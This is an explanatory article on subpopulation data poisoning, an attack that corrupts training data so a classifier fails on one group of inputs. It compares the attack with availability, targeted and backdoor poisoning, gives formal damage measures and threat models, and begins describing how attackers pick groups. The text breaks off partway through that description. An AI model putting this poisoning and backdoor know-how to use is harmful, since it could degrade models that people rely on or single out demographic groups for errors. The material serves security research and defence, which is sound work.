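# Subpopulation poisoning attacks: between availability attacks and targeted poisoning

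## How are poisoning attacks sorted by what the attacker wants?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds corrupted examples to a machine-learning model's training data, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. In a subpopulation poisoning attack, the model makes those mistakes on one kind of input, such as faces from one demographic group or a cluster of similar images, and works normally on everything else. Matthew Jagielski and three co-authors at Northeastern University introduced the attack under that name in 2020. By then, researchers had been sorting poisoning attacks for well over a decade, mostly into those that cause mistakes on all inputs and those that cause mistakes on very few, and the subpopulation attack falls between these two groups.

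### Training, and how strangers' data get into it

Supervised learning, the setting of most of this research, starts from a training set D of n examples. Each example pairs an input x (the pixels of a photograph, the words of an email, a row of census data) with a label y, the right answer. A classifier is a function f that sorts any input into one of a fixed number of classes. A learning algorithm A sets the classifier's parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside it, so as to make a loss small. The loss measures how far the classifier's answers lie from the labels in the training set. For neural networks the usual method is stochastic gradient descent: the algorithm takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss ℓ on that batch, and takes a small step downhill,

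θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(batch, θ_old),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After many such steps the developer measures accuracy on a test set, examples that played no part in training.

That procedure doesn't check whether labels are true, so a falsely labeled example affects the parameters in the same way as a correctly labeled one. Many methods also assume that the training data and the data the model later receives come from the same distribution, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls the stationarity assumption. An attacker who can write some of the training examples breaks this assumption.

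Attackers can often get examples into a training set easily, because developers collect data from more sources than they can vet. OpenAI trained its GPT-2 language model on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and Google trains word-prediction models on data from Android phones. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker could therefore add data to such training sets with a few Reddit accounts or phones. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains expire. According to earlier research cited in *SAGE* (2026), an attacker who bought the expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million images.

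Poisoning attacks have also happened outside the laboratory, in cruder forms. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, includes the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements. In another case, extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels under an antisemitic label to corrupt Google's image search.

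### The common form, and three objectives

In almost every poisoning attack on a classifier, the attacker adds a set D_p of m poison points to the clean dataset D of n examples. The learner, unaware of the poison, minimizes ℓ(D ∪ D_p, f) instead of ℓ(D, f) and produces the model A(D ∪ D_p). The attacker chooses D_p so that this model scores well on the attacker's own objective.

This is one optimization problem nested inside another, which is why poisoning can be hard to do well. The attacker wants the best D_p, but how good any D_p is depends on the parameters that result from training on it, so in principle the attacker has to train a new model to evaluate each candidate. Even the simplest version, in which the attacker can only change labels, is NP-hard to solve optimally, as Cinà and colleagues note in their survey. Random changes can be far less effective than the best ones, so practical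 attacks use shortcuts.

The template does not specify the attacker's objective. Jagielski and colleagues describe the existing objectives with two distributions. D_targ holds the inputs on which the attacker wants errors, and D_clean holds the inputs on which the attacker wants the model to behave as it would have without poison. Target damage is the rise in error on D_targ, and collateral damage is the rise in error on D_clean. The table gives both distributions for the three established classes of attack, using a street sign classifier as the example.

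| Class | Where the attacker wants errors (D_targ) | Where the attacker wants normal behaviour (D_clean) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The whole data distribution | Nowhere | The classifier misreads signs of every kind and its owner has to withdraw it |
| Targeted | One or a few inputs that the attacker knows in advance | All other inputs | The classifier takes one particular photograph of a stop sign for a speed limit |
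| Backdoor | Any input to which the attacker has added a trigger | All inputs without the trigger | The classifier takes any stop sign with a certain yellow sticker for a speed limit |

An availability attack can't cause collateral damage, because the attacker doesn't want to spare any inputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to spare nearly all of them. The backdoor row differs from the others because its D_targ is not part of the natural data. The attacker creates it by altering inputs, for example with a sticker, and must be able to do so while the model is in use.

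This scheme leaves out the cases between D_targ being all inputs and D_targ being a handful of known inputs. Subpopulation attacks fall in this gap, because their D_targ is a whole group of natural inputs, most of which the attacker has never seen.

### A spectrum in 2006, and a spam filter in 2008

People had noticed the in-between region long before. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In March of that year a group at Berkeley published the first version of a taxonomy that others built on for years. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes:

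- Influence. A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or exploits the finished model.
- Security violation. An integrity attack lets something hostile through, as when an intrusion detector passes an intrusion. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.
- Specificity. A targeted attack concentrates on a particular point or a small set of points. An indiscriminate attack has a looser goal, such as any false negative at all.

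Poisoning is the causative half of this space. The original paper calls specificity "a continuous spectrum" and names its two ends. The 2010 version, by four of the same authors, says the other axes are continuous too, but specificity especially so. It also describes specificity by how the harm to the defender is distributed. A targeted attack does a lot of harm on a small number of inputs, while an indiscriminate attack spreads the harm over a broad range of them. Choosing where to concentrate the harm is close to choosing D_targ, which was introduced ten years later.

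The 2006 grid includes something very like a subpopulation attack. For attacks that are causative, targeted and aimed at availability, Barreno and colleagues give the goal of making the system "unusable for one person or service". One service's future traffic is a group of inputs that the attacker hasn't seen.

Two years later, much the same group attacked SpamBayes, a popular spam filter with over 700,000 downloads that learned from the mail its users received. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed an attacker who could send the victim email and choose its text but not its headers. The attacker's messages always entered training labeled "spam", so their labels were, in a sense, all correct.

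An attacker can make later legitimate messages look like spam to SpamBayes by filling spam with innocent words that those messages contain. The filter scores each word by taking the share of spam messages that contain it and dividing by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A word equally common in both gets 0.5, and adding it to more spam raises its score. After some smoothing, the filter combines the scores of a message's most informative words into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message spam above 0.9 and "unsure" between 0.15 and 0.9.

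In the dictionary attack against a spam filter, each poison message contained an entire word list, either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet newsgroups. When poison made up 1% of the training messages (101 added to 10,000), the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most people would switch it off. The 1% figure somewhat understates the amount of poison, because these messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together.

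The focused attack targeted one message the victim had not yet received. The paper's motivating case is a contractor who wants a rival's bid to be filtered as spam, and so sends spam containing the rival's company name, products and staff. In the experiment, the attacker guessed each word of the target message with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. There were only 20 targets, so the 60% figure is rough.

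The study derives the dictionary and focused attacks from the same optimization problem. Let p be a probability distribution over the next legitimate email, m. The attacker picks the attack message a that maximizes the expected spam score of m after training on a. Word scores in SpamBayes don't interact, and raising one can never lower a message's score, so adding words to a never lowers the expected score. If the attacker knows nothing about the mail, p is uniform and the best a contains every possible word, which is the dictionary attack. If p puts all its weight on the words of one known message, an a with only those words does just as well as one with every word, which is the focused attack. Nelson and colleagues remark that real attackers usually have partial knowledge, such as the victim's professional jargon, and leave the best attack for that case to future work.

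They also describe the focused attack as aimed at a specific email "or type of email", and observe that bids may follow a common template. This describes a subpopulation attack, though they don't use the term. But the experiment drew single messages at random and measured success on those same messages, so it did not test whether poison made for one bid would also work against the next. That generalization is what distinguishes an attack on a group from an attack on a list of chosen messages.

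This work also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which trains a small filter with and without each candidate message and rejects the message if including it lowers accuracy. RONI caught every dictionary message and none of the focused ones, since damage to one future email doesn't show on a validation set of other emails. Such a test becomes less effective as the attacker's objective narrows. When Barreno and colleagues tested RONI again in 2010, it removed 7% of focused attack messages if the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% if the attacker had guessed them all.

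### Backdoors, and what happened to the spectrum

Backdoor attacks became a separate class later, usually dated to BadNets in 2017. BadNets added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class, and the resulting model assigned any image with the patch to that class. A precursor from the 2006 worm-detection literature, the red herring attack, relies on removing a feature instead of adding one. The attacker puts a spurious feature into every malicious sample that the defender trains on, so the detector learns to treat the feature as necessary for a sample to be malicious. The attacker then leaves the feature out to evade detection.

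Later work merged two axes of the 2006 Berkeley scheme. In that scheme, "availability" describes a kind of harm and "indiscriminate" describes an attack's breadth, so an availability attack can be either targeted or indiscriminate. Recent work uses the two terms almost interchangeably. Cinà and colleagues title their section on the subject "Indiscriminate (Availability) Poisoning Attacks" and pair targeted attacks with integrity. This grouping suits most published attacks, but it leaves no category for making a system useless to one person or service. I'd guess that is part of why the subpopulation attack looked so new in 2020.

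The merger doesn't cover every attack either. The same survey includes a "sponge" attack, which slows a model's predictions without making them wrong. It attacks availability in the ordinary security sense, but it has no D_targ of misclassified inputs.

### Where NIST puts the subpopulation attack

The closest thing to an official classification is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) whose current edition came out in March 2025. It first divides attacks on predictive systems, including classifiers, by the type of security violation: availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise. Its chapter on poisoning describes four classes. Availability poisoning degrades the model indiscriminately on all samples. Targeted poisoning, in the glossary's words, "changes the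 prediction on a small number of targeted samples". Backdoor poisoning makes the model misclassify samples that contain a particular pattern. In model poisoning, attackers tamper directly with the model's parameters, mostly in federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model.

Subpopulation attacks appear in section 2.3.2, Targeted Poisoning, which counts as an integrity violation. They get one paragraph and have no identifier or glossary entry of their own. The paragraph contrasts them with the section's other attacks, which affect a small set of samples that the attacker selected during training, whereas a subpopulation attack "generalizes to all samples in a subpopulation".

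NIST therefore classes subpopulation poisoning as targeted poisoning, although the attack doesn't meet the glossary definition of that class. This is unlikely to be an oversight, since Alina Oprea co-wrote the NIST report, the 2020 paper and the Cinà survey, whose framework inspired NIST's classes. The placement is reasonable as to the security violation, because the attacker wants particular wrong answers from a system that otherwise keeps working, which is what NIST means by an integrity violation. But it is misleading about breadth, because a reader who looks up targeted poisoning will picture a handful of known inputs. The phrase "all samples" has the opposite problem and overstates the breadth. In the 2020 paper's main image result, the error rate in the attacked group was 74%, so about a quarter of the group was still classified correctly.

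### The other axes

Attackers with the same goal may need different methods, depending on what they control. Suppose an attacker wants a model to misread one stop sign. An attacker who controls the labels only needs to insert several similar images with the wrong label. If someone else does the labelling, the attacker has to use a clean-label attack, in which the poison images are slightly altered but correctly labelled. One such method, feature collision, adjusts the poison images until the model's internal representation of them matches that of the target. This requires some access to the model or to a substitute for it.

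Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about them, and many cases fall in between. Cinà and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows the test inputs that the model is meant to get wrong, which earlier work had left implicit. Targeted attacks depend on this knowledge, and one can't expect them to work on other inputs, even from the same class.

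A third axis is the attacker's control over the data, which includes how many points the attacker can add, whether the attacker can alter or replace existing ones, who sets the labels, and whether the attacker can change inputs at test time. The fourth is the stage of training at which the poison enters. The victim may train a model from scratch on collected data, fine-tune a model someone else trained, or unknowingly outsource all of the training to the attacker.

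These dimensions are not fully independent, although *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a similar set as orthogonal. An outside trainer can't usefully mount an ordinary availability attack, because the customer will check the model's accuracy and reject it. A backdoor requires control of test inputs, whatever else the attacker has. In the spam study, the distribution p represents both what the attacker knows about the mail and which mail the attacker wants blocked, so knowledge and objective are hard to separate even in theory.

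### Is a backdoor a kind of targeted attack?

Papers still differ on whether to treat backdoor attacks as a separate class. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) divides attacks into indiscriminate and targeted, and gives backdoors as an example of targeted attacks. The foundation-model survey divides them into availability and integrity attacks, and includes backdoors among the "targeted behaviors" under integrity. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks as three separate goals. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) also separates backdoors, because they involve manipulation at test time as well as in training.

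In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) write that a backdoor can count as a special case of targeted poisoning because it affects only specific inputs. They add that people often treat it separately because it needs a trigger. They also criticize NIST's categories for overlapping, with model poisoning appearing under three different identifiers, and prefer to sort attacks by technique.

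Whether backdoor and subpopulation attacks count as targeted depends on the definition. Both do if "targeted" means only that the attack spares most inputs, but neither does if it means that the attacker chooses specific inputs in advance and never modifies them. "Untargeted" is ambiguous too. *Exact Certification* defines an untargeted attack as one that lowers overall accuracy "on a chosen dataset", so an attack on one demographic group is untargeted if the chosen dataset is that group.

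In practice, the useful distinction is whether the attacker has to alter the input when the model is in use, but even this distinction is not always clear. Some backdoors have semantic triggers, which are ordinary features of the scene. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any image containing both a bird and a human as a car, and Cinà and colleagues mention sunglasses as a trigger for face recognition. An attacker can put on sunglasses to trigger the backdoor, but many people wear them anyway. The model fails for those people with no attacker present, on natural inputs that a simple rule can identify.

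## What is a subpopulation attack, and in what sense does it lie in the middle?

The formal definition of a subpopulation attack starts from a filter function, a rule that picks out some natural inputs, such as "everyone wearing sunglasses". Most later work cites a 2020 paper for the definition, but Jagielski and colleagues first gave it in a short 2019 paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They already described the attack as an interpolation between targeted and availability attacks.

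### The definition

Fix a learning algorithm A and a clean training set D. The attacker chooses a set of poison points D_p and a filter function F, which returns 1 for an input in the attacked group and 0 for any other input. Two numbers then measure the result:

TARGET(F, D_p) = E[ 1(A(D ∪ D_p)(x) ≠ y) − 1(A(D)(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 1 ]

COLLAT(F, D_p) = E[ 1(A(D ∪ D_p)(x) ≠ y) − 1(A(D)(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 0 ]

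Here A(D) is the clean model, A(D ∪ D_p) is the poisoned model, and A(D)(x) is the clean model's answer for input x. 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For a single example, the difference is therefore 1 if the poison turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it leaves the answer's correctness unchanged. E is the average over fresh examples (x, y) from the data distribution, and the condition after the bar restricts that average to the group or to everything outside it.

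Mistakes that the clean model already made therefore don't count towards target damage. If the clean model is right about only 60% of a group, an attack on that group can do at most 60 points of target damage.

The definition sets no threshold for success. Jagielski and colleagues want large target damage, small collateral damage and few poison points, but don't say how to weigh these against each other. Later papers make the goal more specific. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, count an attack as successful once the model gives the attacker's label to at least half of the group. When they tried requiring the whole group, a few outliers often determined how many poison points the attack needed. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, keep the original measure of damage but also average over the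 randomness of training, and their attacker flips labels already in the training set instead of adding points.

The attacker has to choose F before anyone measures the damage. Otherwise one could take any poisoned model, define F to select exactly its new mistakes, and call the result a perfect subpopulation attack.

### The two limits, with numbers

If F returns 1 for every input, target damage is the rise in overall error, and the attack is an availability attack. If F returns 1 for only one input, the attack is a targeted attack. Assuming the clean model got that input right, target damage is then 1 if the poisoned model gets it wrong and 0 if it doesn't.

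For anything in between, let p be the share of all inputs that belong to the group. Then

rise in overall error = p × TARGET + (1 − p) × COLLAT.

In this example, a developer has 25,000 training points, of which 250, or 1%, belong to the attacked group. The example's numbers are invented, but the sizes resemble those in the image experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, who trained on 25,000 images and split the data into 100 clusters. The clean model is right 90% of the time both inside and outside the group. The attack lowers accuracy inside the group to 40% and leaves accuracy outside it unchanged. Target damage is 50 points, so overall accuracy falls by 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points, from 90% to 89.5%.

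The table compares this with an attack on one input and an attack on everyone, using a test set of 10,000 inputs.

| Attack (invented numbers) | Test inputs under attack | Extra mistakes | Overall accuracy afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known input | 1 | 1 | 89.99% | 0.01 points |
| A group of 1% | 100 | 50 | 89.5% | 0.5 points |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5,000 | 40% | 50 points |

Even slight collateral damage can account for most of the mistakes an attack causes. If the group attack also raised the error rate outside the group by one percentage point, it would add 99 mistakes among the other 9,900 inputs, about twice as many as it causes inside the group, and overall accuracy would be 88.51%.

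Subpopulation attacks do lie in the middle in terms of breadth. An attack that lowers accuracy on its target group by 50 points lowers overall accuracy by 5 points if the group is 10% of the population, and by 20 points if it is 40%. There is no size at which a group attack suddenly becomes an availability attack, but there are practical limits at both ends. Jagielski and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 50 to 400 and found that it made little difference to the attack's success. However, they warn that an attack on a very large cluster may show up in overall accuracy, and at 400 clusters, some clusters had no members in the test set.

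### What doesn't change gradually

Two attackers can each want errors on 100 of 10,000 test inputs and still face different tasks. The first has a list of 100 particular photographs and can adjust the poison until the model gets exactly those wrong, regardless of how it classifies similar ones. The second has a rule, "green cars", that happens to match 100 of the photographs, none of which this attacker has seen. This attacker has to make poison from other green cars and rely on the model to extend the mistake to new ones. As Gupta and colleagues put it, the second attacker aims at a distribution instead of at isolated points.

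*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) gives a reason to think that subpopulation attacks are harder than attacks on specific test examples. It calls lowering accuracy on a freshly drawn test set "strictly more challenging" than planting a backdoor or attacking specific test examples. The remark is about availability attacks, which differ from attacks on specific examples in that the attacker doesn't know the test inputs. An attacker who targets a subpopulation doesn't know them either.

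A subpopulation attack lies in the middle only in the breadth of its damage. Like an availability attack, it has to affect unseen inputs, and as in a targeted attack, the attacker wants to spare everyone else. In a table by Jagielski and colleagues comparing their attack with four others, only theirs both works on unmodified inputs and generalizes to unseen ones. The table omits availability attacks, which also do both.

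Knowledge arguably comes in degrees too. The attacker in the 2008 spam-filter study guessed some share of the words in a future email, anywhere from none to all. The spread of the damage also varies, since poison can carry over to a tenth of the unseen members or to nine tenths. The way researchers score the attack is all-or-nothing, however, because the attacker either had the scoring inputs while making the poison or did not.

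The mechanisms may still overlap. Jagielski and colleagues used Witches' Brew, an existing targeted attack, to attack 30 images at once with 500 poison points. They chose the images either at random from one class or from a single cluster within a class. Averaged over 24 attacks of each kind, the attack caused errors on 7.2% of the random targets and 13.4% of the clustered ones. These were still targeted attacks, because the attacker had all 30 images and success was measured only on them. But the poison seems to have exploited something that the clustered images had in common. If so, it probably also affected other members of the cluster, though the experiment didn't measure this.

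### Is it just a targeted attack under a new name?

There is a reasonable case that a subpopulation attack is a kind of targeted attack. NIST classes it as one, and so does *(A)iSpy* (2026), a paper on malicious code in machine-learning infrastructure. Rose and colleagues concede that their experiments "can technically be viewed as targeted attacks against a set of points". In their formal set-up, the subpopulation is a finite list of points from the clean training data, and the attack succeeds if enough of them get the attacker's label.

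They still describe the target as a group, because the attacker forms it by a general method and doesn't care about any particular member. Their procedure supports this description better than their definition does, because the algorithm adds poison points until the model misclassifies half of the group's members in the test set, rather than half of the listed training points. This measures generalization, although checking the test set to decide when to stop gives the simulated attacker some help that a real one might not have.

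The best-known forerunner is an attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which tried to make an image classifier label green cars as birds. The paper also tested cars with racing stripes and cars in front of vertically striped walls. In federated learning, a server averages the changes that participants make to their copies of a shared model. The simulation had 100 participants, 10 of whom took part in each round. The attacker trained a copy on green cars labelled "bird" and multiplied its changes by 100 so that averaging wouldn't dilute them. After one such submission, the shared model labelled green cars as birds nearly every time, and its accuracy on the main task didn't suffer. The effect faded gradually as other participants continued training.

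Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this attack on a very small holdout set. The dataset, CIFAR-10, contained 30 green cars. They trained on 27 and measured success on 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped copies of the other three. Jagielski and colleagues are therefore not quite accurate when they write that the attack targeted a specific set of images and that nobody evaluated it on a holdout set of green cars. Still, the thousand copies carry little more information about green cars in general than the three cars do. An attack that worked on only half of all green cars would succeed on all three about one time in eight.

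The green-car attack therefore had the goal of a subpopulation attack, years before most people used the term, though the evidence that it achieved this goal is weak. Its method differed because the attacker submitted altered model parameters instead of just contributing data. The attack failed when a single participant only poisoned its own training data in one round.

The objection is partly right, since the goal wasn't new in 2019. But an attack that works on a list of known inputs can fail on a green car that isn't on the list, and measuring only the listed inputs wouldn't reveal the failure. The useful contributions of the 2019 and 2020 papers were a definition that applies to any group and the practice of measuring damage on more unseen members. Rose and colleagues similarly argue that simply extending targeted attacks to groups might overestimate what a subpopulation attacker can do.

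### Backdoors, and who decides when the model fails

A backdoor also generalizes, since any input with the trigger should activate it. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes inputs with a trigger as an "adversarially constructed subpopulation". A filter function could return 1 whenever the trigger is present, but target damage is an average over natural data, where a particular pattern of pixels practically never occurs, so there would be no damage to average.

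This is still true when the trigger looks natural, if the attacker has to add it. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), for example, the trigger can be a pair of black sunglasses, which an image-editing model adds to existing photographs so that the person seems to have been wearing them.

By contrast, the green-car attack used a semantic trigger, which works on unedited images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the attacker can choose either a naturally occurring feature, such as a car's colour, or one that appears only when the attacker wants, such as a special hat. A backdoor triggered by the colour has the same goal as a subpopulation attack, while one triggered by the hat is much closer to an ordinary backdoor, because the attacker has to change the scene, though not the image file.

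If the trigger is a hat or a sticker, the attacker decides when the model fails, whereas a model poisoned against a group fails for every affected member all the time, even if the attacker would prefer that nobody noticed. A developer who tests the model on ordinary data from the right group will see these errors, but ordinary test data won't reveal a backdoor with an artificial trigger.

The subpopulation attacker needs no access to inputs once the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. This attacker can't edit what the cars' cameras record, and altering hundreds of billboards would be conspicuous. But a model that has learned the mistake in training will make it wherever the advertisement appears, with no further effort from the attacker. They also argue that pixel-pattern backdoors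 are weaker than they look, because an attacker who can edit the input at test time could instead craft an adversarial example, an input altered so that even a clean model gets it wrong, without poisoning anything.

### Any wrong answer, or one in particular

An attacker who wants a model to misclassify a stop sign may or may not care which wrong label it gives. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, introduced error specificity as a separate axis for this distinction. An error-generic attacker accepts any wrong class, while an error-specific attacker wants a particular one. This axis is independent of how many inputs the attacker wants misclassified. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that some researchers had used "targeted" for the choice of wrong class, while others used it for the choice of inputs.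 Both uses persist, so an attack on a large group can be called "targeted" merely because the attacker wants every member labelled "bird".

An error-generic attacker chooses poison to maximize the loss on a sample with its true labels, whereas an error-specific attacker replaces those labels with the desired answers and minimizes the loss. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that some of the desired labels can be the true ones, so that the attack affects only certain users. This formulation already covers a subpopulation attack. The attacker labels every green car in the sample "bird" and leaves the other labels unchanged, so a single loss accounts for both the intended damage and the collateral damage to be avoided.

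The definition of target damage counts any wrong answer, though Jagielski and colleagues say it is easy to adapt to one chosen class. In their own attack, they count every error but give all the poison points the same wrong label, so the model learns one particular mistake. *(A)iSpy* includes the chosen class in its description of a subpopulation attack, again using the example of green cars classified as birds. Results under the two definitions aren't directly comparable, because a green car misclassified as something other than a bird counts only under the broader definition. The same poisoned model can therefore never score higher under the narrower one.

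With only two classes, each input has only one wrong answer, so the distinction disappears if all members of the group have the same true label. But in a census dataset, a group such as "divorced craft workers" may include both people who earn over $50,000 and people who don't. A model that predicts "low income" for all of them is wrong only about the high earners. To be wrong about everyone, it would have to predict the opposite of each person's true label. The experiments in *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article that preceded the 2023 paper by Rose and colleagues, avoid this problem by including only the low earners in each group.

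Many attackers want the model to make mistakes in a particular direction. The interactive article gives the examples of a malware author who wants a whole type of malware to be classified as harmless, and someone who wants a hiring model to select members of a demographic group more or less often. In the hiring case, error may not be the right measure, since the attacker cares about how often the model selects members of the group, whether or not they were qualified.

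### What counts as a group

Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to each other under some distance function. The choice of function leads to three rather different kinds of group.

A demographic category is the most familiar. The 2019 paper has the example of an attacker who wants to harm Black men, with the filter

F = 1(race = Black ∧ gender = male).

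This fits the definition if we set the distance between two members to 0 and the distance between a member and a non-member to 1. Any set of inputs is a subpopulation under such a distance, so requiring closeness doesn't exclude anything. The filter can also use information that isn't part of the input. For example, a model trained on face photographs may receive only pixels, while the attacker uses separate annotations of age and race to decide which faces to attack.

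A distance ball contains every input within some radius r of a chosen point c, so F(x) = 1 if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r. It corresponds to ideas of individual fairness, which concern similar people instead of official categories. For images, measuring distance between pixels works poorly, because moving a car slightly to the left changes many pixels. Distance works better in a neural network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image before producing its answer, because images with similar content tend to have similar lists.

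Clustering uses the same internal distances, but an algorithm finds the groups. The algorithm places centres among the data, and F returns 1 for the inputs whose nearest centre is the one the attacker picked. The attacker gives up some control, since the clusters may not match any group the attacker had a reason to harm. Gupta and colleagues say that clusters are easier to poison, but that groups people can describe in words are closer to what real attackers would want.

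An attacker may be able to define a group but not attack it without affecting many points outside it. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line, and two circled sets of points. The line can move so that the model misclassifies only the points in the first circle. But any line that misclassifies the points in the second circle also changes the answers for a large share of the points outside it. Both circles are legitimate filter functions, but an attack on the second would cause so much collateral damage that it would hardly be a subpopulation attack.

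## What must the attacker know and control, and how is the poison made?

Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who leaves poison points where a developer will later collect data. This attacker can add points to the training set but can't change or remove existing ones, and can't alter the inputs the model receives after deployment. The attacker never sees the training set D, the trained parameters θ or the test inputs.

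Instead of D, the attacker has auxiliary data, D_aux, a separate set of examples from the same distribution. The attacker also knows the loss function (always cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers) and has enough computing power to train a model comparable to the victim's. At first the attacker also knows the architecture of the victim's network, meaning the number, types and order of its layers, but a later experiment drops that assumption.

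The auxiliary data are probably the most generous assumption about the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues created them by splitting standard datasets between the victim and the attacker. Each got 25,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and 7,000 images from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs on which the model has to tell men from women. So the attacker had as much data as the victim, collected by the same people in the same way. Jagielski and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to the many public datasets, and earlier work often made it too. But an attacker whose victim trains on a private collection would have to find a substitute, which would probably match less well. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a good generative model might supply the missing data, and leave this to future work.

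The attacker must also control the label on each poison point, a requirement the threat model doesn't mention. Often someone else assigns the labels. For example, a malware author can submit a program to the maker of a malware detector, but the maker's engineers decide whether to label it malicious. The attack as described here wouldn't work unless those engineers mislabelled the poison points themselves.

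### How other attackers compare

The malware example comes from Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, who wanted a more exact way to describe attackers than "white-box" and "black-box". They had noticed that a "black-box" attacker in one study knew exactly how the victim turned raw data into features, while in another the attacker had only the raw data. Their scheme has four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

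- Features: which attributes of an input the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the learning method.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which attributes of an input the attacker can change.

In this scheme, the subpopulation attacker can read every feature and knows the algorithm, but has only instances similar to the victim's, not the victim's own. Suciu and colleagues warn that such an attacker's data may have gaps that the victim's data don't have. Poison that exploits such a gap will work well in the attacker's own tests but less well on the victim. The attacker's leverage covers everything about the added points, though the simplest version of the attack leaves their features unchanged.

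The older terms "gray-box" and "black-box" don't clearly classify this attacker. NIST describes access to identically distributed data and knowledge of the feature representation as a typical gray-box assumption. But it also writes that subpopulation attacks require "minimal knowledge about the ML model", which is close to its definition of a black-box attack. Jagielski and colleagues also describe auxiliary data as a common assumption for black-box attacks.

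The table compares what attackers typically have in published work. There are exceptions in every row.

| Attack | Model and training data | Inputs the model should get wrong | Control over training labels | Control once the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Often full knowledge, but the simplest attacks need almost none | No knowledge needed | Usually | None |
| Targeted | Anything from full knowledge to a substitute model | The exact inputs | Often none | None |
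| Backdoor | Varies, and some versions need the training set itself | No knowledge needed, since the attacker adds the trigger later | Usually | The attacker must get the trigger into the input |
| Subpopulation (Jagielski and colleagues) | Loss function, architecture at first, and auxiliary data in place of the training set | A rule that picks out the group | Yes | None |

Availability attackers vary most in what they know and control. The 2008 dictionary attack required only a word list and the ability to send email. At the other extreme, one of the more efficient and stealthy methods applies only to hypothetical cases in which the attacker controls the entire training set, according to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022). Even attackers who only add points may need to add a great many. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu,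 2022) presents a method that generates tens of thousands of poison points together, whereas most earlier methods generated them one at a time.

A targeted attacker may need much less control but has to know the target. In *Poison Frogs!*, by Shafahi and Huang (2018), the attacker does not control the labels and could leave correctly labelled pictures on the web for a data collection program to pick up. Such a picture could determine which identity a face recognition system assigns to a chosen person. But the attacker makes the poison for one specific test image.

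Backdoor attacks require the most access. According to NIST, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

### Choosing the group: FeatureMatch and ClusterMatch

The attacker lists candidate groups, picks one, and then makes poison for it. Jagielski and colleagues designed these steps so that each can be replaced separately. For instance, an attacker with a better clustering method can use it without changing the other steps. They offer two ways to define the groups.

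FeatureMatch selects examples by their annotations, such as the age and race of the person in a photograph. In tabular data, the columns already provide these annotations. For UCI Adult, a census dataset in which the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, Jagielski and colleagues combined education, race and gender, and kept only groups of 10 to 100 people. For UTKFace, they combined five racial categories with four age bands, giving 20 groups. They also count an earlier attack on machine translation as FeatureMatch, because it affected every sentence containing a particular word.

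FeatureMatch requires no knowledge of the victim's model. On UTKFace, attacks on groups defined by age and race did damage even though the classifiers received only pixels as input. Jagielski and colleagues take this as a sign that models trained to recognize gender had also learned to represent age and race.

ClusterMatch finds groups without annotations, but it does require a model:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on D_aux, ideally with the victim's architecture.
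2. The attacker runs each auxiliary example through the surrogate and records its internal representation at a chosen layer.
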